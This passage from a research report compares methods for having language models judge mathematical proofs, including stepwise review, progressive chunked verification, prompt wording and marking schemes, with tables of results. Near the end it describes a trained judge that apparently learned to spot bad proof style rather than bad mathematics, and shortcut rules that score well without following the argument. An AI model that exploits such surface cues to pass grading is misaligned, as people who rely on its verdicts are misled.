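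The researchers then asked models in three ways to find that mistake. The first prompt gave the model the full view, showing it the whole solution and asking for the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there was none. The second used the prefix view. For each step, it showed the model everything up to that step and asked whether the step was correct. The third did the same but had the model reason in writing before each answer.

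The table gives the results for GPT-4, the best model tested. The figures for the first four puzzles pool the published percentages.

| Prompt | Sound solutions passed, first four puzzles | First mistake found, first four puzzles | Sound solutions passed, brackets | First mistake found, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, one answer | 72% | 42% | 98% | 7% |
| Each step, yes or no | 68% | 53% | 79% | 41% |
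| Each step, with written reasoning | 49% | 43% | 14% | 44% |

Asking GPT-4 about each step helped it find mistakes, especially in the bracket puzzles, where solutions averaged 24.5 steps compared with 5 to 12 for the others. It also made GPT-4 reject more sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each extra question is another chance to report a mistake. The bracket results fit this explanation, because if GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would reject about a fifth of sound 24-step solutions.

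The figures for finding the first mistake count a judge as failing if it rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step, so they don't measure how often judges accept flawed solutions. Tyen and colleagues also tested whether a reported mistake predicted a wrong final answer. On that measure, a judge that rejected everything would score 78. GPT-4 averaged 79 on the first four puzzles with the whole-solution prompt and 81 with the yes-or-no prompt. So on these shorter puzzles, asking about each step mainly helped GPT-4 locate the mistake and barely improved its ability to tell whether the answer was wrong.

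Knowing where the first mistake is remains useful. When the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it continue from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how much of the solution a judge sees, because the judges also used different amounts of computation. The whole-solution judge had to answer in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, without reasoning first. The yes-or-no judge produced one token per step, and the third judge wrote several sentences per step. A model that has to check 24 steps before writing one token may do badly even if seeing the whole solution helps.

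The mistakes also seem to be mostly local. Tyen and colleagues chose puzzles whose mistakes would be unambiguous, and annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. One example looks like an omission. A solution that sorts four words has already placed "hypochlorite" second, but step 4 lists the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa". To notice the missing word, a reader needs only step 4 and the earlier step it builds on, so the mistake is local in this report's sense. The final answer includes all four words in the right order, so checking only the answer would have missed the mistake.

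### Reviewing a proof in chunks

The models in that study are long out of date. In a more recent experiment, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of judge room to reason and measured the resources each used. Their method, described in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, has a model review a proof several times and rejects the proof if any review finds a serious error. They compare three ways of organising the reviews.

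- The simple method repeats a review of the whole proof, for example 12 times.
- The vertical method divides the proof into chunks of a few lines and reviews each chunk once.
- The progressive method starts with a review of the whole proof, then reviews each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a round finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven reviews.

The chunk reviewer's prompt contains the problem, the complete solution and then the chunk, with the instruction to "Check ONLY the given chunk for errors while considering the overall context." Only the verdict is limited to the chunk, so any advantage of this method comes from directing the model's attention rather than from hiding the rest of the text.

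The two prompts also contain different checklists, which matters for whole-argument errors.

| Error | What the whole-proof checklist asks | What the chunk checklist asks |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a different problem | whether the solution derives the required conclusion | nothing |
| Conflicting assumptions | whether the solution adds assumptions to those in the problem | whether the chunk uses assumptions that neither the problem nor earlier steps justify |
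| A case left out | only the question about the conclusion | nothing |
| An answer the problem rules out | only the question about the conclusion | nothing |

A chunk reviewer could still object to a final chunk that draws a conclusion from an incomplete set of cases, because the checklist covers the chunk's reasoning. But the vertical method has no check for whether the solution answers the problem, and the progressive method checks this only once, in its first round.

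On 1,000 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, switching GPT-5-mini from one ordinary review to the progressive method cut the share of flawed proofs it accepted from about 34% (implied by the published F1 score) to 18%. It also raised the share of correct proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%.

The next table compares costs on a subset of 300 solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a smaller open-weight model. Token counts are per solution, with input and output tokens weighted by their prices.

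| Method | GPT-5-mini, F1 | GPT-5-mini, tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, F1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of the whole proof | 0.78 | 2,976 | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Twelve reviews of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Progressive, up to seven reviews | 0.85 | 7,147 | 0.79 | 11,680 |

The progressive method came close to or slightly beat twelve full reviews at a fifth to a third of the cost. Dividing the proof may not explain all of that saving, because the progressive method also stops when it finds an error, while the simple method runs all its reviews in parallel. A judge that reread the whole proof and stopped at the first serious objection would also save a lot on flawed proofs, but the table doesn't include one.

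The vertical method is a cleaner test of dividing a proof because it never reviews the whole. Huang and colleagues report that it detected errors better than repeated full reviews using a similar amount of computation, but that its performance varied more between datasets. It was also inefficient because it examines every chunk closely, even when a quick reading would have exposed an obvious error.

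The researchers reread a sample of proofs that the benchmark labels correct but the progressive method had rejected, and found that some of the rejections were justified.

| Judge | Rejections examined | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

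The stronger models' true rate of false rejection is probably well below the measured one. However, the researchers were assessing their own system's objections, and the published review covers only cases where the system rejected a solution that human graders had accepted. The counts also don't separate local errors from whole-argument errors. That breakdown would have been valuable here because human graders had missed these mistakes.

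A second experiment used the judges to guide a solver. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad when asked directly, 17 when it revised its proofs in response to repeated full reviews, and 22 with the progressive method. The progressive method also used a quarter fewer tokens than the full reviews. However, four of its five extra points came from one problem, and each problem had only one final proof, so the difference could easily be luck.

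### Twenty-one research-level proofs

Sun tested four judges, all versions of GPT-5.4, on harder mathematics, using 21 AI-written proofs for problems from FirstProof. Experts consider 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The first judge assessed the whole proof with an ordinary prompt. The second did the same inside a coding agent, with instructions to be strict and read sentence by sentence. The third split the proof into small steps and wrote a plain analysis of each. The fourth was Sun's own agent, which made the lists of context and outside knowledge described earlier and also had to support every outside claim with a proof or a precise source.

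| Judge | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Plain analysis of each step | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The whole-proof judge caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. Sun's agent rejected all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. The plain stepwise judge also made three errors, one false acceptance and two false rejections. Most of the gain over the whole-proof judges therefore seems to come from writing about each step, and the agent's stricter bookkeeping replaced one false acceptance with one false rejection.

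Two of the valid proofs that the agent failed to verify answer the same FirstProof question. Both divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which would make the division impossible, but specialists take for granted that the entries in this setting are positive. The agent's objection follows from the definition as written, and a reader outside the field might well have raised it too.

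Sun attributes the failures of whole-proof judges to "context poisoning". Plausible statements in a long proof can hide a flaw, so a model that reads it all may accept the flaw or doubt sound steps. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because Sun also instructs the agent to read the full proof first. If context poisoning were the cause, a judge that saw only one step and its premises should do better than one that also saw the surrounding text, but Sun didn't include that comparison. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well: the agent did more work on each step. It continues until it has verified every step, confirmed a flaw or gone five rounds without progress. Sun doesn't report how many tokens each judge used.

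The scoring also favoured judges that went through the steps, because they got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if they also identified a faulty step.

Ten invalid proofs are too few to settle which method is better. A judge that catches all ten could still accept as many as 26% of similar invalid proofs, at 95% confidence. The agent's lead over the whole-proof judge is about two proofs. If two equally good judges disagreed on two invalid proofs, the same judge would be right both times in half of such cases. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because it tests the judges on the same ten proofs.

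The two errors the whole-proof judge missed were local, so the agent's advantage on this test doesn't show that it is better at noticing misread problems or missing cases.

In one follow-up that does concern assumptions, Sun took the proof with the false rule about the Euler characteristic, removed a second argument that depended on it, and ran the agent ten times. The agent correctly rejected the proof nine times. But where it marked the step as flawed, it said the step contradicted the local context, which is not a valid objection inside a proof by contradiction.

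Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, without any stepwise procedure. Sun suspects that the model had seen FirstProof material in training, since the problems and expert comments are public. That possibility is a reason for caution about every score on this test. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered, as it did when Park and colleagues asked models to find omissions.

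### Requiring every step to pass

In a fourth comparison, the whole-solution judge did better. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had a model divide a proof into steps, then prompted it again with each step highlighted and asked whether that step was correct. A proof passed only if all its steps did. This method had higher precision than a single verdict on the whole proof, meaning that a larger share of the proofs it accepted were correct. But it also rejected many more correct proofs, and its overall accuracy was clearly lower. The researchers mention an earlier study in which judging steps improved results, so the outcome may depend on the details.

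They think the strict rule for combining verdicts is the likely cause, since false alarms add up over the steps, as in the bracket puzzles. Sun's agent and the progressive method share this weakness, but each has some protection against it. The agent re-examines a supposed flaw before confirming it, and the progressive method's reviewers have instructions to overlook minor faults.

The stepwise method also uses more computation, since it needs one call to divide the proof and another for each step. With the same computation, a whole-proof judge could have made several attempts, so the comparison, if anything, favored the stepwise judge.

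The wording of a whole-proof prompt made a very large difference in the same study. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B three prompts, one each from *PROCESSBENCH*, *The Open Proof Corpus* and Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. They tested it on proofs from three 2025 competitions and on solutions to 19 difficult problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions to the 19 problems had the right answer, so both error rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

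| Prompt from | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted | Right-answer solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PROCESSBENCH* | 18% | 99.9% | 54% | 25% |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | 23% | 99.96% | 44% | 33% |
| Huang and Yang | 58% | 87% | 8% | 84% |

Every row uses the same model and the same view. Huang and Yang's prompt greatly reduced false acceptances, but the judge then rejected 84% of the solutions with right answers. Some of those rejections may be justified, because a flawed derivation can still reach a right answer. Even so, if a study compares a strict stepwise judge with a lenient whole-solution judge, the difference in results could come more from strictness than from whether the judge evaluates steps or whole solutions.

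Mahdavi and colleagues also show that a judge can score well without following the argument. On the test set from *The Open Proof Corpus*, a small classifier that receives only a numerical summary of the problem and proof reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. A simpler rule accepted a proof only if the problem did not contain the word "triangle" and the proof contained a row of three hyphens. It reached 65%, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, use hyphens to separate sections. Both the classifier and the rule could recognise a missing case only by chance.

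A model can also learn to exploit the same kind of pattern during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on human verdicts from the corpus. With the corpus's own prompt, 54% of the competition proofs the model accepted were correct, up from 23% before training. Among the problems with numerical answers, 63% of accepted solutions had the right answer, up from 60%, a change within the normal variation between runs. The researchers suspect that the model had mainly learned to recognise bad proof style, such as missing justifications, rather than bad mathematics.

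Whole-proof judges also accept seriously flawed work by weaker models. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that an open-weight model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. It still accepted some flawed proofs when given a correct solution, or when the final verdict was the majority of five.

### Pipelines with several stages of grading

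Some systems divide the grading, rather than the solution, into steps. For example, one model call might list possible errors, a second check the list, and a third assign points. Each call can still read the complete solution, so the system's success or failure is poor evidence about judging solutions step by step.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested five models on two sets of competition solutions with human grades. It reports that three popular multi-step pipelines, Debate (in which models argue about the grade), G-Eval and Chain-of-Verification, consistently did worse than simpler methods. The most consistent method was a single call that explicitly compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It had one of the three highest correlations with the human grades for each of the five models, and the highest for three of them.

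*RefGrader* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. When grading in one step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably identified incorrect solutions but awarded partial credit poorly. A pipeline that first derived a marking scheme from reference solutions, then graded in several stages, agreed more closely with human graders.

The two results are compatible if much of the benefit comes from the reference solution. The best single-call method in the first study used one, as did the successful pipelines in the second. Debate can give a judge more opinions about a proof, but it doesn't add information about what a correct proof should contain.

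Neither result measures how often a judge accepts a wrong solution. Correlation measures whether a judge ranks solutions as humans do, and a judge can do that while giving every solution too many points.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured the effect of reference material more directly. They collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems and had experts grade each proof from 0 to 7. They then had six models grade the proofs in a single pass, with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. Every judge had the problem and the complete proof.

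The table shows the average difference between the model's grade and the experts' grade, in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

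A marking scheme helped all six judges more than a reference solution did, and five of them did better with the scheme alone than with both. Without either aid, every judge was too generous, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. With both, o3's average error in either direction almost disappeared. Scoring too generously is the equivalent, on a points scale, of accepting a wrong solution, and the marking schemes clearly reduced it.

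The published example of a grading scheme suggests why. The problem is to prove that a particular polynomial with no repeated roots has at least one non-real root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same place, two for deducing that a third has two zeros in a row, and two for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real. A proof that doesn't justify the reduction can earn at most 6 points. One that stops after the second stage can earn at most 3, and one that only tries specific examples earns nothing.

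This list specifies what a solution by this route should contain before the judge reads it, so the judge can check for missing items, as with the list of expected cases described earlier. The scheme also makes the judge less likely to be influenced by the solver's misreading of the problem. These are reasons to expect marking schemes to help especially with whole-argument errors, but Ma and colleagues measured grades, not how well judges detected each type of error.

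Part of the improvement may also come from giving the models the same marking schemes the experts used, which showed how many points the experts would deduct for a given fault. A judge could find exactly the same faults with and without the scheme and still come closer to the experts' grades with it. The effect on ranking, which depends less on the exact deductions, was smaller for the best judges. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement about the order of the proofs, o3 rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with both aids. DeepSeek-R1 improved much more, from 0.10 to 0.43, so the schemes did more than correct its overly generous grading.

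Mahdavi and colleagues found that a marking scheme helped only slightly when the verdict was pass or fail. With the prompt from *The Open Proof Corpus*, adding a scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 24%. This fits the idea that schemes help more with deciding how much a fault matters than with finding it. But the two studies used different judges and proofs, so they don't settle the question.

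Ma and colleagues also tried pipelines that first identify errors and then assign a grade, or that have the model reconsider its first evaluation. Their final system, ProofGrader, is simpler. It runs a strong single-pass judge several times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then combines the grades. This reduced the average difference from the experts' grades to 0.93 points. When ProofGrader chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a basic pass-or-fail judge's and 4.62 for an expert's.

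ProofGrader can't work in the same way on an open problem, because nobody has a reference solution. Even for competition problems, the marking schemes weren't always right. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Human graders could depart from a scheme when a proof took a different valid route, and the best instructions for model judges would have to allow the same. Otherwise a judge may report a missing step that the proof doesn't need.
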